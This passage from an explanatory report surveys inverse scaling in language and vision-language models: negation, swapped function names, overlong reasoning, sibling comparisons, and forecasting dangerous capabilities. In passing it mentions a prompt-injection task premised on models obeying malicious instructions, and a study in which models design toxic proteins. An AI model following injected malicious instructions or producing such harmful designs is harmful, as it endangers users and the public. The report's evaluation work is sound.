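Wei and colleagues classify the first six tasks as U-shaped, the next four as inverse and the last as rising. The steady decline seen among smaller models had therefore reversed in larger ones on more than half of the tasks.

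The U-shaped label covers very different results. On Hindsight Neglect and Sig Figs, the 540B model scores higher than every smaller model. On the other four U-shaped tasks, it scores below the 1B model, although on NeQA the gap is only 11 of 300 questions. Size also isn't the only difference between these two models, because the 1B model was trained on 40 billion tokens and the other three models on 780 billion.

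Even the count of U-shaped tasks changed during the research. In an early version of their paper, Wei and colleagues accidentally swapped the 62B model's scores on Hindsight Neglect and NeQA, so they counted one U-shaped task too few. A later version reported that Redefine still showed inverse scaling with an example in the prompt, but that result came from an error in the released dataset.

### Does one example reveal an ability?

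Wei and colleagues then put one solved example from the same task before each question. Of the four tasks that had shown inverse scaling, Redefine became flat and the other three became U-shaped.

A single solved example is unlikely to teach a model a new skill. If one example restores the score, the model could probably do the task already and had misunderstood the prompt. On Redefine, for instance, one example raised the 540B model's score from 44% to 69%. The lower score didn't reflect a lack of ability, but the decline was still real for anyone who used the original prompt, and most people don't include solved examples when they use a chatbot.

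Not every improvement shows this much. On Into the Unknown, the example raised the 540B model's score from 37% to 48%, which is about chance. The model no longer favored the wrong option, but it showed no sign of finding the right one. When Wei and colleagues added step-by-step reasoning to the example and let the model write out its own, the score rose to 83%, which is better evidence that the model can do the task.

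The choice of example matters too. The official examples were drawn at random, so each question came with a different one. When Wei and colleagues used the same example for every question, the 540B model scored 0.2% on Pattern Match Suppression instead of 24.4%, and the trend stayed inverse. Some of the random examples may have resembled the question closely enough to reveal the answer.

Failure to improve is also weak evidence. In *Beyond Positive Scaling*, Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) tested models on questions containing negation. One 175B model from OpenAI scored 31% with no examples, 9% with a few plain examples, and 89% with examples that included reasoning. An evaluator who stopped at the plain examples would have concluded that the model couldn't handle negation.

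Step-by-step reasoning does not always help either. It lowered PaLM 540B's score on Sig Figs to 33%, from 73% with the same fixed example. On Resisting Correction, the 1B model's score fell from 96% to 0.8%. Wei and colleagues attribute such drops to the small model's limited ability to reason in steps. But the scoring had also changed, from comparing probabilities to looking for an exact answer in generated text, so the 1B model may have lost points for format. Scores under this prompt can therefore rise with model size partly because the prompt lowered the small models' scores.

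### How two rising skills produce a falling score

Zhang and colleagues give the clearest explanation of a U shape. Their benchmark, NeQA, negates ordinary two-option questions. For example, "A beagle is a type of…" becomes "A beagle is not a type of…", with the options "dog" and "pigeon", so the correct answer changes from "dog" to "pigeon".

Answering takes two skills: knowing the answer to the original question and noticing that the negation reverses it. Let k be the chance that the model knows the original answer, and s the chance that it takes the negation into account. If it does, it is right when it knows the answer. If it doesn't, it is right only when it gets the original question wrong. The expected score is therefore

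score = k × s + (1 − k) × (1 − s)

The same formula can be written as 0.5 + 2(k − 0.5)(s − 0.5). As long as s is below 0.5, more knowledge lowers the score. Zhang and colleagues found that knowledge rose fairly steadily with model size, while the handling of negation stayed near zero in smaller models and then rose quickly. The invented numbers below follow the same pattern.

| Model size | Knows the answer (k) | Handles negation (s) | Score |
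|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| 3 | 70% | 5% | 32% |
| 4 | 80% | 30% | 38% |
| 5 | 90% | 80% | 74% |
| 6 (largest) | 95% | 95% | 91% |

Neither skill gets worse, but the score falls by 18 points before it recovers. The trend would look like inverse scaling if the family stopped at size 3, and like ordinary improvement if it began there.

Zhang and colleagues measured both skills separately, so the formula can be checked. For the second skill, they asked models whether a sentence and its negation were the same or different. Since guessing gets half of these right, s is twice the accuracy minus 1. The table applies the formula to OpenAI's GPT-3 Text Series.

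| Model | Original questions | Same or different | Predicted NeQA score | Actual NeQA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 41% | 63% | 54% | 61% |
| babbage | 47% | 49% | 53% | 53% |
| curie | 51% | 50% | 49% | 48% |
| davinci | 88% | 51% | 14% | 31% |
| davinci-v2 | 94% | 95% | 85% | 56% |
| davinci-v3 | 95% | 99% | 93% | 71% |

The formula predicts the fall and the recovery but exaggerates both. Recognizing that two sentences differ is probably easier than using the difference to answer a question. Zhang and colleagues intended the formula to explain the shape of the curve, not to predict exact scores. The test also had only 100 questions.

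This family is also weak evidence that size alone causes the recovery. According to Miceli-Barone and colleagues, all three davinci versions have 175 billion parameters. The score fell as the models grew and rose again when OpenAI changed the training.

A better test is to alter one skill and see whether the curve changes. Zhang and colleagues told the original GPT-3 models that a negation reverses the answer. The formula predicts that this hint would raise the largest model's score from 27% to 58%, and the measured score rose from 33% to 51%. None of the three smaller models improved by more than a point, so the inverse scaling curve became U-shaped.

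They also trained GPT-2 models of several sizes further on movie reviews, each followed by a sentence such as "This does suggest it is good" or its negation. After one pass through the data, larger models did worse on negated sentences when 0.01% of the training sentences were negated. At 0.1%, accuracy fell and then rose with model size, and at 1% it rose steadily. Training for three passes also shifted the trend toward improvement with size. The explanation is that models learn common patterns before rare ones, so a small model, or one that has seen few negations, never learns to handle negation. The experiment used small models and artificial text, but it is the strongest evidence for a mechanism behind any of the contest's tasks.

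### Swapped function names

Miceli-Barone and colleagues looked for inverse scaling in computer code. Python lets a programmer reassign the names of its built-in functions. After the line `len, print = print, len`, `print` returns the length of an object and `len` displays the object. The swap is unusual but simple, and any later code has to follow it.

The researchers took 1,000 functions from public code on GitHub, and for each one they:

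1. chose two built-in functions that the code used
2. wrote a prompt with a line swapping their names, followed by the function's opening line and description
3. compared the probability the model gave to the original code, which was now wrong, with the probability it gave to a corrected version.

Every model gave the wrong code a higher probability than the correct code on every question, so accuracy was zero at all sizes and could not fall. The loss still got worse with size, because larger models were more confident in the wrong code. Loss here measures how little probability a model gives to the correct code. If that probability drops from 1% to 0.01%, the loss doubles from 4.6 to 9.2, but accuracy stays at zero.

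The correlation between model size and loss, both on logarithmic scales, was 0.97 for GPT-3 and 0.94 for both Meta's OPT and OpenAI's InstructGPT. A value of 1 would mean a perfectly steady increase. The correlation was 0.46 and 0.10 for two CodeGen families, which had extra training on code, and 0.01 for Google's FLAN-T5. The decline appeared in several families of text models but not in all families, and each correlation is based on only four to six model sizes.

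The proposed explanation is that larger models have learned the usual meanings of the names more firmly. If so, swapping less familiar names should have a weaker effect. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested this on the four GPT-3 models by swapping functions from the projects themselves or from outside libraries. The larger models still did worse, but the losses were smaller, as expected.

They also showed chat models both versions of the code and asked which was more likely to be correct. Two Claude models chose correctly 10% to 18% of the time, and the one that was probably larger did better. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored below 4%. All four scored far below the 50% expected from guessing.

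### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

Newer models can also use more computation on each answer by reasoning for longer, which usually helps up to a point. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy tends to rise with the length of the reasoning, peak and then fall. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports that longer reasoning starts to do harm at about 2,000 tokens for easy problems and 8,000 for hard ones. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes extra reasoning that is harmful from extra reasoning that is only wasteful.

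Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy and tested nine reasoning models on them. In one setup, they asked for different amounts of reasoning. In the other, they let each model answer every question five times and compared its shorter answers with its longer ones.

The simplest task mentions two objects, such as an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probability or pieces of code, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 got nearly everything right without extended reasoning. With long reasoning, its accuracy was only about 85% to 90% when the distractions were mathematical and about 80% when they were code. OpenAI's o3 stayed accurate on the mathematical version and improved with more reasoning on the code version. With five mathematical distractions,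 DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest.

The result for R1 is weaker evidence than the one for Opus 4. R1's accuracy fell only in the comparison of its own shorter and longer answers, and a model may write more because it has become confused. Opus 4 also got worse when the researchers asked for more reasoning, which tests the effect of length directly.

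Another task was to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. With more reasoning, Opus 4 gave more weight to sleep and stress and less to hours of study, which was the best predictor. Giving it solved examples largely corrected this. The third task used logic puzzles that require combining many clues. Opus 4, o3 and R1 all did worse on their longer answers, but the results were mixed when the researchers set the amount of reasoning.

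Truncation can't easily explain the counting results, because the questions need almost no reasoning and the models could use up to 16,000 tokens for reasoning and another 10,000 for the answer. In the recorded reasoning, the simple answer comes up, but the text then returns to the distractions. A higher cap would not fix this and might make it worse. Truncation is harder to rule out for the puzzles. Gema and colleagues estimate that solving the largest one takes about 6,400 tokens, but that assumes no backtracking.

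The distractions also had to look relevant to do much harm. When Gema and colleagues replaced them with remarks about philosophy, cognitive biases or AI alignment, accuracy fell by at most about two points. Longer reasoning also did little harm on ordinary arithmetic tests. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found a similar pattern on four other benchmarks. Without distractions, longer answers were less accurate on two benchmarks and more accurate on the other two. When misleading material was added, longer answers were less accurate on all four, for every model tested.

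These experiments compare a model with itself, but they matter for siblings because a larger model may reason for longer by default. Suppose a smaller model averages 400 reasoning tokens on a task and scores 96%, while its larger sibling averages 3,000 and scores 88%. If the larger model scores 97% when limited to brief reasoning, the decline came from its default reasoning length, which a user can change, and not from its extra parameters. The evaluator should run both siblings at several reasoning budgets and compare them at similar actual lengths, since models don't always stick to their budgets. If the larger model trails at every length, reasoning length doesn't explain the decline.

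### What newer models score

Most of the original failures have shrunk or disappeared. GPT-4 already scored 100% on Hindsight Neglect and nearly 100% on Modus Tollens and Repetitive Algebra, although it did worse on Memo Trap than every GPT-3 model. Gema and colleagues later ran nine of the contest's tasks on Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3, all released in 2025. All three scored above 98% on Modus Tollens at every reasoning length, and most of their scores on Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra were close to perfect.

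More reasoning generally helped on the contest's tasks or made no difference. An exception was Memo Trap, where Sonnet 4 scored lower with extended reasoning, while o3 and o4-mini improved. The three models come from two companies that don't publish model sizes, so the results show that the old failures have mostly gone but not how scores now change with size. The study also left out Sig Figs and Prompt Injection. McKenzie and colleagues had expected Prompt Injection to be among the most persistent problems, because a model that follows instructions better may also follow malicious ones.

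Some newer models still failed when function names were swapped. Miceli Barone, Belle and Payani (2025), in *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models*, gave the two-version test to GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, which scored 1.65% and 2.80%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4.1 nano's score to 14.35% but GPT-4o mini's only to 1.90%. DeepSeek R1, which was trained to reason at length, scored 94.0% on a tenth of the questions. Current methods can therefore solve the task, and training a model to reason seems to help far more than prompting it to.

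The best-supported remaining declines are narrower than the contest's results once suggested. Long reasoning still makes some models worse when a prompt contains misleading material that looks relevant. Some released vision-language models also score below smaller siblings in particular categories. When Saxena and colleagues reran 375 cases with step-by-step prompts, the smaller model kept a net lead of at least five questions in 96 of them.

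## Comparing released siblings that differ in more than size

The 375 cases that Saxena and colleagues found all compare released siblings. Besides size, these models can differ in training data, later tuning and *image encoder* (the component that turns a picture into tokens for the language model). The larger one can therefore be truly worse at a task for reasons unrelated to its number of parameters.

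### How siblings' training differs

Each Qwen3-VL model comes in an "instruct" version, which answers directly, and a "thinking" version, which reasons at length first. The two versions have the same number of parameters but differ in their later training. The table gives their scores from the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* on BLINK and on CountBench, a counting test.

| Test and version | 2B | 4B | 8B | 30B-A3B | 32B | 235B-A22B |
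|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK, instruct | 53.8 | 65.8 | 69.1 | 67.7 | 67.3 | 70.7 |
| BLINK, thinking | 57.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 | 68.5 | 67.1 |
| CountBench, instruct | 88.4 | 84.9 | 80.5 | 89.8 | 94.9 | 93.0 |
| CountBench, thinking | 84.1 | 89.4 | 91.5 | 90.0 | 94.1 | 93.7 |

On BLINK, the 8B model outscores the 32B model only in the instruct versions. In the thinking versions, the 32B model leads by 3.8 points. On CountBench, the instruct scores fall by 7.9 points from 2B to 8B, while the thinking scores rise by 7.4. Size alone can't explain these declines, because the thinking models come in the same sizes. The cause could be the later training or the lack of reasoning before the answer, and these scores don't show which.

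Smaller siblings may also get training that larger ones don't. Qwen's developers used *distillation*, in which a model learns from a stronger one, to improve their "lightweight" models. They first trained the small model on answers from stronger models. The small model then generated its own answers, and training moved its token probabilities closer to the stronger model's. A small model trained this way could outscore a larger sibling trained without distillation.

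Siblings trained with the same recipe can still get different training questions. Before reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, the developers had each model try every question 16 times and removed the questions it got right more than 90% of the time. A stronger model would have more questions removed, so it would train on a harder set than its smaller sibling.

The published scores can also reflect different sampling settings. On text-only tests, the developers ran the 2B, 4B and 8B instruct models at a temperature of 1.0 and the larger ones at 0.7.

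Another possible difference is *contamination*, meaning that a model saw test questions during training. Suppose two siblings would each get 70% on unseen questions, but the smaller one's training data included 40 of the 150 questions in a category. If it gets 95% of those right, it will score 76.7% and lead by 6.7 points. Saxena and colleagues could not rule out contamination, but they were mainly concerned that larger models had seen more of the questions, which would usually hide a decline rather than create one. The best check is to write new questions of the same kind, for example by cutting jigsaw pieces out of new photographs, and see whether the gap remains.

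### The vision-language study

Saxena and colleagues drew their 19 models from four families: Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Gemma 3 and Molmo 2. Each model answered 29,386 questions. They used uncompressed weights, greedy decoding and a cap of 2,048 tokens, with thinking modes turned off. On most multiple-choice tests, they asked for only the letter of the answer. A program read the answers, and GPT-5.4 judged the 0.4% that the program couldn't resolve.

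The benchmarks divide their questions into categories, or *subtasks*. In each of the 375 cases, the smaller model has a net lead of at least five questions. These cases cover 115 of the 222 subtasks and make up 3.6% of the comparisons. The rate was 14.4% on BLINK, but 2.3% on MMMU, a test of university-level knowledge, and 1.2% on the school science test ScienceQA.

Few of these cases are part of a steady decline. Of the 171 family-subtask pairs with at least one case, 87% have scores that both rise and fall as model size increases. In the three families with more than two sizes, the smallest model beat the largest by the required margin in only 9 of 666 comparisons: five in Gemma 3, four in Qwen3-VL and none in InternVL3.5. Molmo 2 has only two sizes, and its 4B model beat its 8B model by that margin in 20 of 222 subtasks.

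Thirteen subtasks had cases in at least three families, whereas we would expect only about four if each family's cases had fallen at random among the 222 subtasks. This suggests that something about those thirteen is hard for larger models, but the comparison isn't quite fair because a subtask with many questions can reach a net of five more easily in every family.

The evidence for any one subtask is weaker. Sixteen cases remain significant after correcting for all 10,434 comparisons, and recalculating the p-values from the published counts identifies them.

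| Subtask | Family of the smaller and larger model | Significant cases |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic detection (finding the real photograph) | InternVL3.5 | 4 |
| Jigsaw | Qwen3-VL | 2 |
| Jigsaw | Molmo 2 | 1 |
| Autonomous driving | Qwen3-VL | 3 |
| Multi-view reasoning | Qwen3-VL | 2 |
| Basic economic principles | Gemma 3 | 1 |
| Particle motion and energy | Gemma 3 | 1 |
| Celebrity recognition | InternVL3.5 | 1 |
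| Cross-image matching | InternVL3.5 | 1 |

All four families appear in the table, but jigsaw is the only subtask with significant cases in more than one family. The three driving cases all involve the 235B Qwen model, which scored below its five smaller siblings on those 100 questions. In one example, it called a red traffic light yellow, while the 2B model got the color right.

### Checking the design and the encoders

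The larger model in these cases is often a mixture-of-experts model. When Saxena and colleagues excluded those models, 193 cases remained, and eight subtasks still had cases in at least three model families.

Some siblings are also close in size. Requiring the larger model to have at least twice as many total parameters left 326 cases. Requiring at least twice as many *active* parameters, the ones a model uses for each token, left 239, or 2.9% of the remaining comparisons. The rate was 6.1% among the comparisons this second rule removed, so the number of cases depends considerably on how we measure size.

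The image encoder also varies within two of the families. Qwen3-VL uses an encoder of about 0.3 billion parameters for its 2B and 4B models and one of about 0.4 billion for the rest. InternVL3.5 switches from a 0.3 billion parameter encoder to a 5.5 billion one starting with its 38B model. Of the 375 cases, 271 compare models with the same type of encoder. In the InternVL3.5 cases where the encoders differ, the larger model always has the larger encoder, so a smaller encoder can't explain its lower score.

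### Checking the answers

If the larger model tends to pick certain answer positions, the order of the options could produce a gap between the two models. When Saxena and colleagues reordered the options in six of the strongest BLINK cases, the smaller model stayed ahead every time, but its lead sometimes shrank a lot. On the jigsaw questions, reversing the options cut the 4B Qwen model's net lead over the 32B model from 30 to 9.

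The researchers also reran these cases in the original order on different hardware, which changed the net by as much as 11 questions. That is a concern for the weaker results, because 259 of the 375 cases have a net of 10 or fewer questions.

The reruns also show that the smaller model isn't always good at the task.

| Subtask and models | Guessing | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
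| Jigsaw, Qwen3-VL 4B and 32B | 50% | 80.7% | 60.7% |
| Jigsaw, Molmo 2 4B and 8B | 50% | 80.0% | 58.7% |
| Multi-view reasoning, Qwen3-VL 8B and 32B | 50% | 51.9% | 24.1% |
| Forensic detection, InternVL3.5 2B and 30B-A3B | 25% | 23.5% | 2.3% |

The smaller models can clearly do jigsaw questions, while their larger siblings do them badly. In the other two subtasks, the smaller model does no better than guessing, and the larger one does far worse. One multi-view question asks whether a camera is moving left or right. The 32B model scored 24%, which guessing would rarely produce on two-option questions, so it is probably detecting the movement but naming the wrong direction. It still scored only 28.6% when the options were reversed, so a preference for one letter doesn't explain the result.

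Multi-view reasoning is also the only subtask with cases in all four families, but the Molmo 2 case is odd. Exactly one of the two models was right on 131 of the 133 questions, so they almost always gave opposite answers, as would happen if one always answered "left" and the other always "right". The 4B model's net lead of 15 questions could then just reflect which answer was more common in the key.

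Faulty questions could also favor the smaller model. Three of the researchers examined 127 questions that only the smaller model had answered correctly. By majority vote, they judged 107 of the larger model's answers (84.3%) to be genuine errors and 20 to involve a faulty or ambiguous question. They found no correct answers that the software had rejected for their format. The researchers deliberately oversampled questions that AI judges had flagged as faulty, so the share of genuine errors may be higher among all questions that only the smaller model answered correctly. In a larger sample of 1,300, GPT-5.4 classified 97.4% as genuine errors.

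A genuine error by the larger model doesn't mean that the smaller one knew the answer, since it may have guessed correctly on a two-option question. The researchers also didn't check the questions that only the larger model got right in the same way, so we can't tell from the result how faulty questions affected the overall gap.

### The step-by-step rerun

The original prompts asked for an immediate answer, which may have hurt larger models more. When Saxena and colleagues reran the comparison with step-by-step answers, the median net fell from 8 to 0. The smaller model was still ahead by at least five questions in 96 cases, but the larger model was ahead by that much in 101.

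On average, the larger models gained 5.2 points of accuracy and the smaller ones lost 3.9, so more than two fifths of the narrowing in the gap came from the smaller models getting worse. Some of both changes may be regression to the mean.

The results varied by benchmark. On MMMU's test questions, only 8 of 105 cases remained and 41 reversed. On BLINK, 40 of 95 remained, as did 17 of 35 on MME, which includes recognizing scenes and celebrities. This may be because step-by-step reasoning helps a model use what it has recognized in a picture but doesn't help much if it has misread the picture.

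Other vision-language results suggest that larger models don't improve on every question. In *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran 26 Qwen and InternVL models on pictures of different sizes and followed each question across the models in a series. In 30.7% of these histories, average accuracy stayed below 20%. The probability of the correct answer rose by more than 0.05 from the setting with the least computation to the one with the most in 32.1% of these low-scoring histories, but fell by more than 0.05 in 27.8%.

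Accuracy on harder questions can therefore rise or fall, and a subtask with many of them may decline even when the overall benchmark score improves. However, the study doesn't isolate model size, because its measure of computation also includes the number of image tokens, and the larger models often had different encoders.

### Total and active parameters

A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Qwen3-VL 30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token, so it is much larger than the dense 4B model in total parameters but slightly smaller in active ones.

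The choice of measure changes the shape of the scaling curve. The jigsaw scores below come from the accuracies and gaps that Saxena and colleagues published.

| Qwen3-VL model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Jigsaw score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 2 billion | 2 billion | 64.7% |
| 4B | 4 billion | 4 billion | 84.0% |
| 8B | 8 billion | 8 billion | 71.3% |
| 30B-A3B | 30 billion | 3 billion | 60.0% |
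| 32B | 32 billion | 32 billion | 62.0% |
| 235B-A22B | 235 billion | 22 billion | 70.7% |

In order of total parameters, the scores peak at 4B, fall until 30B-A3B and then recover. In order of active parameters, they also peak at 4B but then fall at every step, from 84.0% to 71.3%, 70.7% and 62.0%. An evaluator could describe the same results as a temporary dip or a lasting decline, depending on which parameter count they use.

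The 4B model's 24-point lead over 30B-A3B is the largest net result in the study, but it isn't a reversal if we count active parameters, because 30B-A3B has only about 3B of them. The 4B model's 22-point lead over the dense 32B model is better evidence of a decline, because the 32B model is larger in both total and active parameters. The choice of measure also matters on VlmsAreBlind, a test of simple questions about lines and shapes, where the 32B instruct model beats the 235B one by 87.0 to 80.4. That result is a reversal only by total parameters, because the 32B model has more active ones.

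Neither measure is right for every task. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained many mixture-of-experts models on the same 125 billion tokens. They varied the network's width, the number of experts (8 to 256) and the number used for each token (2 to 16). This let them increase total parameters while keeping active parameters nearly constant.

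Adding experts steadily lowered the training loss and improved scores on TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge, and HellaSwag, which tests common sense. On the math test GSM8K, accuracy rose at first, but adding experts beyond a certain number could lower it. Models with more active parameters reached a higher peak accuracy on math. Even at the same training loss, models that used more experts per token reasoned better.

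In a controlled experiment, Nakamura and colleagues found a real decline: math performance rose and then fell as models grew. All the models had the same amount of training data, so the larger ones had fewer tokens per parameter, and the result doesn't show that large models are inherently worse at math. Reasoning was best at around 20 tokens per total parameter, or about 6 billion parameters for 125 billion tokens. A larger model might need more data to keep improving. Neither reinforcement learning nor extra computation at test time removed the decline.

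### Families that isolate size

To measure the effect of size, researchers need models that differ only in size. The models should have the same design, see the same data in the same order, and have the same later training, or none. Pythia, an older model family, comes close. According to *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025), the Pythia models were trained on identical data with the same procedure and differ only in parameter count.

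It also helps if the developer releases *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved during training. If a 12B model trails a 1.4B model at the end, the checkpoints can show whether the larger model was always behind or fell behind late in training. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses checkpoints from Pythia and from the newer OLMo-2 family, which has 1B, 7B and 13B models.

With only one training run of each size, a gap between two models could still be due to luck, because a model's random starting values affect its score. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides ten runs for each of five sizes, all on the same data, with 154 checkpoints per run. Suppose scores vary between runs of the same size with a standard deviation of 3 points. The gap between one small and one large model would then have a standard deviation of about 4.2 points, even if size had no effect. Averaging ten runs of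 each size would reduce this to 1.3 points. However, the largest of these models has only 410 million parameters, so they can't show what happens at the size of modern products.

Irregular scaling is common even among models from controlled experiments, and much more common than inverse scaling. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, scores fell, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to fit a curve, or showed no trend.

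Even when training is well controlled, the testing method can produce an irregular curve. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in two such studies and highlighted three whose trends differed between them. Performance on CommonsenseQA was non-monotonic in one study and improved cleanly in the other, although both trained models on some of the same text. The studies differed in model design, question format and number of answer options, among other things. On the reading test BoolQ, one study showed no trend because its models were too similar in loss. A controlled family therefore needs all the earlier checks on prompts and scoring.

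Training loss can also help separate a difference in data from a difference in size. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes earlier work that found that loss tracks capability across different sizes and designs as long as the training data stay the same. If two siblings trained on different data, the one with the lower loss may not be more capable. The math results from Nakamura and colleagues show exceptions even when the data are identical.

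### What evaluators can claim

To show that one release is worse than another at a subtask, an evaluator needs a gap that is unlikely to be chance, and tests in which both models' answers were complete and correctly scored. The evaluator doesn't need to know whether size, distillation or the image encoder caused the gap. For example, the evidence is good enough to say that Qwen3-VL 32B is worse than Qwen3-VL 4B at BLINK's jigsaw questions when both answer directly. Someone choosing between the two for a similar task needs to know that.

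The claim that size makes models worse at this subtask needs much more evidence. The score should fall across several sizes in a family with matched training, by more than it varies between training runs, and the decline should also appear in other families. The vision-language study doesn't meet this standard for jigsaws because the strongest results come from two families whose models may differ in training data and later tuning.

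If the developers release the base models, an evaluator can give the small and large ones the same post-training and test them again, which costs less than building a new family. If the larger model then scores higher, the original post-training is the more likely cause of its lower score. If it still trails, the cause could be its size or its pretraining, and the evaluator can separate those only by comparing models with matched pretraining.

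## How misread rankings distort forecasts of dangerous capabilities

Evaluators usually use test scores to predict when AI models will be able to do something dangerous. They plot the scores of existing models against size, training compute or release date, fit a curve, and extend it to a score that would worry them. The largest models strongly influence the curve, and developers have the most reason to filter them. Mistakenly ranking a model one place too low can therefore shift a forecast by years.

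### Decisions that depend on low scores

Some developers set *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which they commit to stronger protections. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it turned on protections meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical skills make and use chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Although Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, it acted because it could no longer clearly rule it out, as Ho and Berg (2025) explain in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*.

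Automatically graded benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg argue that a low score on such tests is a good sign, while a high one is ambiguous because real laboratory work is much messier than a quiz. This is sensible if the scores are accurate, but it places the most trust in low scores, which can also result from refusals, output caps and failed answer extraction.

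Proposals to slow AI development depend on predictions too. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes using pretraining loss to inform shared safety standards. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, summarizes the plan in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Each lab would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Before paying for a training run, a lab would want to know whether the new model would cross the limit.

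### How one bad score moves a forecast

In this invented example, a developer tests three sibling models on a set of dangerous tasks and treats a score of 70% as the threshold. The developer converts each score p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because scores can't exceed 100% and log-odds often give a straighter line.

| Training compute | True score | Log-odds | Measured score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
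| 1 unit | 11.9% | −2.0 | 11.9% | −2.0 |
| 10 units | 26.9% | −1.0 | 26.9% | −1.0 |
| 100 units | 50.0% | 0.0 | 35.0% | −0.62 |
| Compute at which the line reaches 70% | about 700 units | | about 9,400 units | |

The true log-odds rise by 1 with every tenfold increase in compute. A score of 70% has log-odds of 0.85, so the line reaches it at 10^2.85, or about 700, units of compute.

The measured scores differ from the true scores only for the largest model. A filter blocks 30% of its answers and the software marks them wrong, so its score drops from 50% to 35%. The best-fitting line through the measured scores rises by only 0.69 per tenfold increase in compute, and it reaches 70% at about 13 times the compute at which the true line does. If the developer's compute grows fourfold a year, the forecast date for reaching 70% is almost two years too late.

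With three evenly spaced data points, the slope of the fitted line depends only on the first and last, so the middle score can't correct for a bad score at the end. The wrong line still comes within four points of all three measured scores, and a developer who saw the plot would probably conclude that progress was slowing a little. If the filter kept blocking 30% of every later model's answers, the measured score could never rise above 70%, however capable the models became.

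The largest model's score on all the tasks could be anywhere from 35% to 65%, depending on how many of the refused tasks it could have answered correctly. At 65%, the line reaches the threshold at about 180 units, less than twice the largest model's compute. A developer that follows Anthropic's rule for Opus 4, which is to act when it can't rule out the danger, would have to plan for the next model to cross the threshold.

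### Errors in both directions

Routing requests to a weaker model can make scores plateau regardless of the newer models' ability. Last Week in AI (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, passes cybersecurity requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, like Claude Fable 5 before it. If every task in a test were rerouted this way, both products would get Opus 4.8's score, and a chart of Anthropic's public models would be flat. The chart would correctly show what the public could get from the products, but it wouldn't help predict what Anthropic's next model could do.

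A test's limits on models can also hide a change in the pace of progress. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures of AI progress, and the one built from the WeirdML V2 benchmark showed none. That benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on such conditions, so gains seen elsewhere may not appear there. A forecaster who relied on this benchmark alone would have missed the acceleration.

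Extrapolating a real decline can also produce a bad forecast. On the betting task Hindsight Neglect, the two smallest PaLM models scored 46.7% and 20.0%. A log-odds line through those two scores predicts about 2% for the 540B model, but it scored 88.3%. If the task had measured a dangerous capability, a forecaster relying on that line would have expected larger models to be safer.

Errors in the small models' scores push the forecast the other way. Suppose the largest model's score in the invented example is right, but the smallest model loses half its correct answers to bad formatting and scores 6%. The line becomes too steep and reaches 70% at about 330 units instead of 700. The developer would tighten its protections too early, which costs money and delays useful products, but it would not be caught unprepared.

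Accurate scores can still overstate what a model can do in practice. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, examined recent AI agents' code that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. METR's *Notes* report that the people who maintain the software would not have accepted roughly half of it. Missing answers and unrealistic tests therefore bias a forecast in opposite directions, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

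### Low ability that looks like good behavior

A model can fail to produce anything harmful because it refuses or because it isn't capable enough. If an evaluator mistakes a lack of capability for refusal, the next larger sibling may unexpectedly produce harmful output.

Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) separate the two in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*. They gave 32 models 631 prompts that asked for the design of a toxic protein, and ran each response through a series of checks:

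1. Did the model comply?
2. Did it produce a sequence that looks like a natural protein?
3. Did a separate program predict that the protein would be toxic?

The *Functional Harmfulness Rate*, the share of prompts whose responses pass every check, ranged from 0% to 50.7%. The five models that refused more than 90% of prompts all had rates of 1.1% or less. Nine others each refused at most 6% of prompts but still had rates below 5%, which Quan and colleagues attribute to limited biological ability.

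The Qwen3 models show why this matters for forecasting. The 8B model had a rate of 2.1% even though it refused nothing. The rate rose to 3.5% at 14B and 11.6% at 30B, while refusals stayed below 5%. A developer that credited the 8B model's low rate to good training would have had no reason to expect the rise.

Models with similar harmfulness rates can also have very different abilities. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3 had almost the same rate, 24.1% and 24.4%, but GPT-5.2 refused 42.3% of the prompts and DeepSeek-V3 refused none. GPT-5.2 succeeded on about 42% of the prompts it did not refuse. Across all 32 models, refusal rate and harmfulness rate were almost uncorrelated (−0.05).

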